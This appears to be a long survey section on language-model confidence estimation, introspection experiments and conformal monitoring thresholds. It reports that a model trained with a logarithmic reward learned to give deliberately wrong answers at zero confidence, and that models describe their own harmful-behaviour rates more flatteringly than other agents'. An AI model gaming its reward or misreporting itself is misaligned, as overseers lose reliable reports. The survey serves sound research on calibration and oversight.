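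Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on internal activations. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may have shrunk since.

Semantic entropy cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. If a model has learned a popular misconception, all ten answers agree and the entropy is 0. The method also produces false alarms. When asked for the launch date of a television service, the model sometimes gave the day and sometimes only the year, and the method counted these as different meanings. A request such as "name a city in France" would cause a worse false alarm, because ten different cities can all be right.

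Long texts take more work to check. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers per question. This method detects invented details well, but checking one paragraph can take dozens of queries.

### Confidence stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This works even with commercial models that don't provide their output probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were puzzles about physical scenes, some required exact arithmetic, and some asked for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest asked about things that only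 someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

| Test-taker | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guesser who always states 25% | 0.1875 |
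| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The best models scored about the same as the human volunteer, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the answers right. It would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time, and its actual score was 28% lower. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time, but actually scored about half that. By this measure, the volunteer was much better at telling good answers from doubtful ones. This comparison is limited because it relies on one person, who had internet access and a minute per question.

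Stated confidence tends to cluster at a few values. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's figures were either close to 25% or above 80%. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), three smaller open models solved mathematics problems, and fewer than 5% of their stated figures were below 50%. The figures were as high for wrong answers as for right ones. According to work cited in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), this is partly because the stated figure depends too little on the answer the model has just given.

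A model's stated confidence may measure something other than accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated word probabilities tracked correctness. It is a separate question whether stated confidence reflects anything about the model's internal state.

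Models generally give better figures after answering than before. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a percentage at both points:

| Model and task | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
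| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

In mathematics, Claude's estimates of whether it would answer correctly were no better than chance before it attempted the problem, but much better after it saw its own solution. On logic puzzles, seeing the solution made its estimates worse, perhaps because a long argument looks convincing even when it is wrong. Kale limited every output to 450 tokens, which is short for hard puzzles, so the models might do better in ordinary use.

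Two annotators also sorted 200 of the models' wrong answers by cause. On average, the models were most confident in answers that contained invented facts (84% before answering and 76% after) and least confident in answers with reasoning mistakes. A user who relies on the stated confidence is therefore least likely to catch invented facts.

### Reading internal activations

Before a language model picks a token, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers mark answers right or wrong, record the activations for each, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart.

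The simplest probe is one direction, the average activation of right answers minus the average activation of wrong ones. If right answers average (3, 1) and wrong ones (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0), and a new answer scores higher the larger its first number. Real activations have thousands of numbers. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, estimated such directions from 50 marked questions for each of 12 models. On three tests of knowledge, the direction did worse than the model's own output probabilities in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26 percentage points.

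The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, where the direction beat the output for 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. The direction seems to detect whether the text of an answer is true, which the outputs of small models reflect poorly and those of larger models reflect better. For the largest Qwen2.5 model tested, the direction no longer had an advantage.

Other recent comparisons also found little or no gain on single answers. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding activations to everything visible in the output raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another. On a second task, where the output alone was nearly enough to detect errors, the gain was less than 0.005 for both models. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports that, for a Qwen model that writes code, the probe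 had an AUROC of 0.677, lower than the 0.703 for word probability.

A probe can also succeed by recognising hard questions instead of wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this early in a model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Once question difficulty was accounted for, the activations added little to predictions of correctness across different questions. They could still separate right from wrong attempts at the same question, which is more useful for choosing between several drafts.

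Probes need labeled examples, and they often fail on questions unlike those examples, which is when a warning matters most. The activation classifier that Farquhar and colleagues tested did worse when it was trained on questions from one dataset and tested on another.

### Agents that take many steps

Activations look more useful when a model works through a task over several turns. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) had three open coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters carry out about 2,200 tasks that involved running Bash commands, querying SQL databases or writing Python functions. Each model had up to ten turns per task and saw the result of each action. A program checked whether the model had succeeded.

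The researchers compared four ways to estimate the probability of success:

- **Word probability:** one overall figure for everything the model wrote, adjusted to match past success rates.
- **Word probability over time:** a classifier that also sees how that probability changes during the task.
- **Movement of the activations:** a classifier that sees how far the hidden state shifts between reasoning, action and feedback.
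- **Activations at each action:** a classifier that reads the hidden state at the end of each action, averaged over the task.

Averaged over the three models, the AUROCs were:

| Task | Word probability | Word probability over time | Movement of activations | Activations at each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| SQL | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Python | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

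For every model on every task, the best method was one of the two that used activations. But tracking how activations moved was no better on average than tracking word probability over time, so most of the benefit came from reading the hidden state at the actions themselves.

Word probability often had the lowest calibration error despite its poor AUROC. For DeepSeek-Coder on Python, its calibration error was 0.002 and its Brier score was 0.230. The model completed 35.6% of these tasks, so predicting a 35.6% chance of success for every task would have given a Brier score of 0.229. The word probabilities therefore gave almost no information about which tasks had succeeded, making them a real example of System A from the earlier comparison of scores.

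This result is compatible with the one from Armstrong and colleagues. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of one letter captures the model's whole decision, whereas a single figure for ten turns combines the few words that decide the outcome with hundreds that don't. The agents' classifiers were also trained and tested on the same kind of task, so how well they would work on a new kind is unknown.

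An agent that acts in a physical or simulated world can misread its surroundings as well as plan badly. In *Uncertainty in Action*, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) therefore asked language-model agents in Minecraft to rate their confidence in what they saw and, separately, in what they planned. The researchers checked the first rating against the game's own data and the second against success on 30 tasks, from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond. Prompting the agents to reason in steps improved calibration, as did having them consider other actions or look at the scene again. The agents still struggled when several explanations fitted what they saw.

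Models can also be overconfident when they act. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) recorded what one model believed before each move in a game with hidden information. Of the 62 captures the model made with high stated confidence, one was correct. Four other set-ups showed a weaker form of the problem. A model can still win the game despite this overconfidence, so its win rate would not reveal the problem.

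### Other languages and local facts

Most of these figures come from English. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared English with 16 African languages by testing seven open models on professional translations of the same 500 exam questions. The AUROC of word probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

The models' confidence may look worse in those languages only because the models get more questions wrong there, since confidence may be less informative on hard questions in any language. Grimbly tested this by dropping the easier English questions until English accuracy fell to the African level. The gap almost disappeared, because English confidence was also poor on the remaining questions. When Grimbly instead matched questions by their difficulty in English, most of the gap remained. But accuracy was still lower in the African languages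 at almost every level of difficulty, so the data cannot show whether the confidence is weaker or the questions are harder for the models.

To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only the 7.6% of African-language questions it was most confident about. Recalibration cannot raise that share, because it does not change how the answers rank by confidence.

Kale's results for Marathi, an Indian language, separate the effects of language and knowledge more directly. Machine-translating the English questions barely changed the accuracy of the two models' self-assessments. Three native speakers then wrote 201 new questions about local events reported by Marathi news outlets. The calibration error of GPT-5.4's advance estimates rose from 0.205 on the translated trivia to 0.421 on the local questions. Claude's rose from 0.122 to 0.378, and both models' advance AUROCs fell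 below 0.56. The local questions differed from the trivia in other ways, but the pattern suggests that a strong model's self-assessment depends more on whether it has encountered the subject than on the language of the question.

### Why training rewards guessing

A language model first learns to predict text, which tends to make its word probabilities well calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If the probabilities were consistently too high or too low, rescaling them would improve the predictions, so training removes the mismatch. A calibrated model can still be wrong, and they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model of this kind should get about 20% or more of birthday questions wrong.

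Later training that rewards good answers often worsens calibration. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less well afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same problem in their own models, but dividing all the scores used to compute the probabilities by 2.5 largely fixed it. With two options, this reduces a confidence of 99% to 86%. Since a single divisor was enough, the training had mainly made the probabilities too extreme rather than changing their order.

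Kalai and colleagues trace the habit of guessing to the way developers grade answers. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 10% sure of a birthday would average 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know", so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

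"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each test state a confidence target t in its instructions, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%. With a target of 75%, a model with 80% confidence in its answer has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain.

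This argument explains unwarranted answers better than inflated confidence percentages. Right-or-wrong grading does not take into account the confidence a model states, so it neither directly rewards an inflated figure nor corrects it.

### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the stated confidence part of the grade. In their method, called RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and its reward is

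R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. At a confidence of 0.5, the figures are 0.75 and −0.25.

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 100% confidence, its expected score is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4. If it states 70%, its expected score is 0.49, which is the highest it can get. In general, a model with a chance p of being right gets its highest expected score, p², by stating p. Because p² rises with p, the model still gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

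Not every proper scoring rule has this last property. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalty has no limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model can exploit this by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. If the two parts of the reward have equal weight, such an answer scores 0, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success scores 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a small test. The model trained with the logarithmic score soon gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy zero. The model trained with the Brier score got 34.4% of the answers right and had a calibration error of 0.02.

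Damani and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning made calibration worse on ordinary question sets, while RLCR improved it with no loss of accuracy. RLCR also improved calibration on kinds of question that were not in the training data.

Wang and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model had shifted the few confidence values it usually gave to fit its average accuracy. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

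The clustering of a model's stated confidence before training may limit what reinforcement learning can teach it. Reinforcement learning can only adjust what the model tries, and its push towards or away from any figure is provably at most proportional to how often the model states that figure. If the model says "30%" once in a thousand answers, it rarely gets the chance to learn that 30% would have earned a higher reward.

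Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a preparatory stage that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. For each question, the researchers sample 50 answers and give each one a confidence target halfway between the share of answers that were right and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% were right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, so the average target is still 0.6. Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers balanced the training set to include equally many examples of each target. The model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones. Wang and colleagues then applied five reinforcement-learning methods, including RLCR, with and without this stage. Across 16 sets of mathematical and general reasoning problems, models trained with it were better calibrated and better at separating right answers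 from wrong ones, with about the same accuracy.

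## Whether a model's report about itself reflects its internal state

When a language model says it is 60% sure of an answer, that figure could depend on something inside the model, such as how firmly it learned the fact. Or the model could have reasoned that questions of this kind are hard and that language models often get them wrong, which an outsider could do just as well.

Suppose language models give the right date for 40% of minor medieval battles. A model that states 40% confidence for every such date is perfectly calibrated, but an overseer with a record of past results could have produced the same figure without asking the model. A model that states 90% for the dates it has learned and 10% for the rest can also be well calibrated, and it gives the overseer information that the question does not contain. A model's report is more useful than outside observation only when it provides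 this kind of information.

Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour. The paper also describes a language model that, after writing a sentence, could name its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Later work found that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence, which any reader could see, so this was not privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models also predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures.

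This problem does not arise with Sherstan's agents, because the designer wrote the rule that computes their expected error U, so it is known what U responds to. A language model's stated confidence comes from the same network that produces the rest of its text, and that network has learned from many human statements about being sure or unsure.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

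- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
- **Grounding:** the report would change if the internal state were different.
- **Internality:** the model does not work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model internally registers a fact about its state before or while reporting it, and does not just translate an impulse into words.

A model that correctly calls itself a transformer meets only the first condition if it simply learned that sentence in training.

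### Recognising a familiar name

Language models can often distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Lindsey summarises earlier work which found that a model does this with a dedicated circuit, a group of network components that together do one job. The circuit appears to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the person or thing named.

The circuit therefore resembles a visit count more than a measure of error. It responds to the name, much as another circuit might respond to whether a word is French, and its response need not depend on what the model can retrieve. People can also mistake familiarity for knowledge, because the feeling that they will remember something may come from familiarity rather than from the memory itself.

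A simple classifier can sometimes predict a model's internal state from two names in the prompt at least as well as the model can. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which models read statements that contradicted facts they had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome. After seeing labelled examples, each model had to predict how strongly it held the learned fact, on a three-level scale computed from its activations. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48%. Singh and colleagues then trained a classifier on only the models' initial codes for the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma. The models may have some access to their own beliefs, but this task does not require it.

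### Predicting one's own behaviour

The least strict test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict properties of its own responses to hypothetical prompts. They trained a second model on records of the first model's actual behaviour, so that it had the same evidence. In experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, they found that the first model predicted itself better. When they changed its behaviour, its predictions changed to match, which would be surprising if it had only memorised facts about itself. They did not find this ability on more complex tasks or on tasks unlike those in training.

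In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in models without special training. Across four tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In one task, a model had to name a particular word of its upcoming reply, such as the third, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.2 could also partly predict what it would choose in ethical dilemmas after long reasoning. Its predictions were closer to those eventual choices than its immediate answers were.

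Such an advantage could arise in two ways without the model inspecting its internal states. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that differences in training data or design could alone make one model hard for another to predict. A model can also simulate itself. For example, it can name the third word of its reply by starting to compute the reply and picking out that word. No other model can do this as exactly, so Singh and colleagues accept that it would be a form of privileged access. But simulating an answer does not show the model whether the answer would be right.

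Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested a broader kind of self-knowledge. They measured how often models behaved in certain ways across nine sets of tests, covering flattery, lying under pressure, breaking rules and other behaviour. One set measured accuracy on questions from different academic subjects. The twelve entries, from six companies, included three frontier models, each run with and without reasoning. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with what a model actually did, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no correlation.

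| Source of the prediction | All nine sets | Accuracy by subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from the same description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 | 0.62 |
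| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 | 0.83 |

An overseer can learn much more about which subjects a model is weak in from other models' results than by asking the model. This is partly because the models found the same subjects hard. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy was specific to one model, which left little for self-knowledge to add. On tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, about 97% was specific to one model, but self-prediction was weak there too. Those tests are less conclusive because the model saw only the start of a long interaction.

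Overall, a model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. When models worked from a description, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues, because the two studies tested different kinds of self-report. A model computes its response to a single prompt while reading that prompt, so training could connect a report to that computation. But a rate of behaviour over hundreds of situations may not exist anywhere in the model at any one moment. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the specific predictions they had practised, but the training changed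 their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

The same distinction applies to reliability. "Is this answer right?" is about a computation the model has just performed, whereas "How often are you wrong about medieval history?" is about an error rate. Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own past results, which raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. A separate model given the same records reached 0.28.

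### Concepts placed in the activations

A stricter test changes the model's internal state, so that researchers know what a true report would be. Lindsey's method, concept injection, works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations after a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The resulting list of numbers, a concept vector, represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought, and ask whether it detects one.
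3. Add the vector to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and answers.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, names the concept, and reports an injection before mentioning the word.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the Claude models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, neither model reported one. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Random vectors worked less well, producing 9 detections in 100 trials even at a much greater strength.

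A second experiment tested whether Opus 4.1 uses its earlier activations when nobody asks it to introspect. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant the word. Injecting a different concept, or injecting the same one only after the reply, did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on its earlier activations, not only on whether the word fits the conversation.

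The ability is narrow. When the prompt did not explain the experiment and only asked whether anything was unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. The model also added details that nobody could verify, such as that a thought felt "overly intense". After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything but then said that the ocean was calm.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what may happen inside a model, based mainly on Gemma 3 27B. "Gate" features normally promote the answer "no". An injected concept activates many weaker features, which together suppress the gates and allow a "yes". When the researchers reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This is direct evidence of grounding because the report depends on a traceable chain of events inside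 the network.

Ordinary prompting may also understate the ability. Removing the model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied having been injected. Adding a document that argued AI introspection was possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

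### What the model has detected

A model could detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but identified the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Of its wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". At one setting, the model also claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands when a concept was injected. It reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same setting, so a general tendency to answer yes cannot explain the whole effect.

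Singh and colleagues question whether models detect an internal change at all. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added a condition in which they told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often classed these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when given a third option for a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

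Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, provided the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. They kept the text the same, injected a concept at one of ten positions or nowhere, and asked the model for the position. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the correct position in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions, though the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well. They also found components that help choose the reported position. Redirecting these components to another position usually changed the answer to match.

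However, locating an injection may be easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal processing of one of nine sentences. The model identified the right sentence 89.6% of the time, and a simple classifier that used its activations did so 99.1% of the time. Even when the network had random, untrained weights, the classifier reached 37.2%, well above the 11.1% expected by chance. The injection leaves a trace so easy to detect that a model could report it without any general ability to examine its own processing.

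Singh and colleagues apply a stricter standard, requiring the model to represent something about its own representations. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold, they note, could detect injections reliably without meeting this standard. For transparency, though, an overseer may not need the model to meet it. U is also a simple rule, and it is useful because people know which errors it responds to. The more serious problem for an overseer is that a report of "something unusual" doesn't show whether the model's answer is wrong.

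### Comparison with sham interventions

The strictest of the three tests pairs each intervention with a sham, an otherwise identical run in which the researcher changes nothing, so a model that always reports a change scores no better than chance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) applied this test to eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered their activations while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. Ferrara also compared their reports with those made after random disturbances and with the guesses of a copy of the model that saw only the text.

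No model could reliably tell interventions from shams. The most precise estimate, from 11,216 pairs of runs on two of the models, was an AUROC of about 0.5007, which is roughly chance. A smaller comparison of all eight models, with 508 pairs, was also at chance. The activations did contain the information, since a simple classifier reading them identified interventions with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other, and made no errors on its test examples when it read later layers. After training to report such changes, a version of one model classified all 100 new interventions and all 100 shams correctly. The test could therefore detect the ability when a model had it, and the models without this training failed at turning the information in their activations into a report.

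*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap between a model's internal state and its reports, using an injected "pain" state. The state changed the model's behaviour and remained detectable where the answer formed, and the model could name it perfectly after training. Without that training, the model's reports exceeded those in matched controls in only one comparison, by 2.2 percentage points.

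Ferrara's result is consistent with Lindsey's because the test conditions differed. Opus 4.1 noticed meaningful concepts injected at a layer and strength chosen to make detection likely, while Ferrara tested other kinds of alteration on open models of at most 15 billion parameters. The injection site also matters. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from the first layer to the seventh, their model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. Ferrara, however, varied the depth in three models and still found nothing. Together the studies suggest that some models can report some internal changes under favourable conditions, but that an overseer cannot assume any given model can.

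Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Ferrara tested, always answered that nothing had changed, but it tended to state lower confidence in that answer after a real intervention, with an AUROC of 0.647. A model's stated confidence can therefore depend on its internal state even when its answer does not. This does not establish introspection, because the intervention might lower the stated confidence directly, without the model detecting any change.

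### What would decide between the readings

An experiment on stated confidence would have to separate three possibilities: that the model draws on what it knows, that it notices any disturbance, or that it reasons from the question. Researchers could start with a question the model usually answers correctly and then make one change at a time. Each reading predicts a different pattern in the model's confidence:

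| Change | Draws on its knowledge | Notices any disturbance | Reasons from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the retrieval of this fact | Falls | Falls | Stays the same |
| Disrupt something irrelevant by the same amount | Stays the same | Falls | Stays the same |
| Make the question look harder without affecting accuracy | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |

The model should give its confidence before it answers, since otherwise it could notice a mistake by reading its own text. A second model that sees only the question would provide the outsider's estimate. None of the injection studies above ran this experiment. Their models reported on the intervention, not on whether an answer to an ordinary question was likely to be right.

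A matching pattern of confidence would not show how the model produced it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) show how researchers might check. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters with hidden preferences, such as how much a buyer of washing machines cares about noise and price, but never trained it to describe those preferences. Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its descriptions had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

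The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one described its preferences accurately. For each model, they measured which parts of the newly trained weights contributed to its choices and which to its descriptions. The similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. Accurate descriptions thus tended to come from the same parts of the network as the choices they described.

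Applied to confidence, the method would test whether the components that retrieve a fact also determine how sure the model says it is. If a separate circuit for familiar names mostly determined the stated confidence, the similarity should be low, even if the confidence figures were well calibrated. The method needs full access to a model's weights, and so far it has worked on preferences that researchers deliberately trained into a model. It is unknown whether it would work for knowledge that a model picked up in ordinary training.

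## Using self-assessment to monitor a system in operation

To act on a certainty measure, a designer builds a monitor around it. A monitor has three parts: a measure, such as the expected error U or a model's stated confidence, a threshold at which it raises an alarm, and a response to the alarm. The best response depends on what the system can safely do and on the cost of a false alarm:

| Response | What it requires | Cost of a false alarm |
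|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A task that is safer at low speed | Lost time |
| Abstain | A task that can wait or go undone | An answer or action that would have been right |
| Ask a person | Someone who is available and knows the answer | That person's attention |
| Stop | A safe way to stop | The rest of the task |

### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 predictions and 200 of them are wrong. Its alarm flags 80% of the wrong predictions and 5% of the right ones.

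| | Wrong predictions | Right predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |

If a system makes 10,000 predictions and 200 are wrong, an alarm that flags 80% of the wrong predictions and 5% of the right ones will sound 650 times. Only 160 of those alarms, about one in four, will be real, because right predictions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If only 20 predictions were wrong, the same alarm would sound 515 times and be right 16 times. If 2,000 were wrong, 1,600 of its 2,000 alarms would be real. An alarm that performs well in a test with many failures can therefore give mostly false alarms in a system that rarely fails.

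In the first case, a person has to check about four alarms to find one error. This is worthwhile if the harm from an undetected error outweighs the effort of four checks. The error rate among predictions that raise no alarm is 0.43%, compared with 2% overall. The 40 missed errors stay hidden unless someone checks unflagged predictions, and a random sample of 500 of those would contain only about two errors.

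False alarms also add up over time. If a monitor checks a robot at 100 steps of a task, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, it will interrupt 63% of the runs that would have gone well. The designer therefore has to set the false-alarm rate for the whole run.

### Setting the threshold from past data

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version that needs only normal cases:

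1. Collect n normal cases that played no part in training.
2. Compute the measure for each case and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α, and set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Raise an alarm when a new case scores above the threshold.

With 99 past cases and a tolerable false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. A new normal case from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 old ones. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the measure used to score the cases is poor.

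The guarantee therefore does not limit missed failures. An alarm based on random numbers would also meet it but would catch only about 5% of failures. To limit misses, the designer needs a record of past failures. Under a related rule from Angelopoulos and Bates, a designer who wants to miss at most 10% of failures and has 1,000 on record must choose a threshold that misses no more than 99 of them. With fewer than nine failures on record, only an alarm that always sounds can meet the target.

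The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose a robot spends 90% of its time in corridors, where the alarm never goes off falsely, and 10% on ramps, where it goes off in half of normal cases. The overall false alarm rate is the guaranteed 5%, but the alarm is almost useless on ramps. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, note that an exact guarantee for each case is impossible without assumptions about the data. A designer can still set separate thresholds for corridors and ramps if there are enough past cases of each.

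### When conditions change

The ranking argument fails if new cases come from different conditions. A change in how often each kind of case occurs is fairly easy to correct. If ramps now make up half of the robot's trips instead of a tenth, but the ramps are like the old ones, the designer can give past ramp cases more weight. This correction does not help if the ramps have become slippery.

Angelopoulos and Bates show that when conditions change gradually, the false-alarm rate can exceed its target by at most twice the average distance between past and present conditions, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. If that distance is 0.1 for every past case, a target rate of 5% could rise to 25%. Giving recent cases more weight reduces the average distance, but the threshold then rests on fewer cases and is less stable. In practice, nobody knows the distances exactly. *A Gentle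 Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) proves a similar limit for time series.

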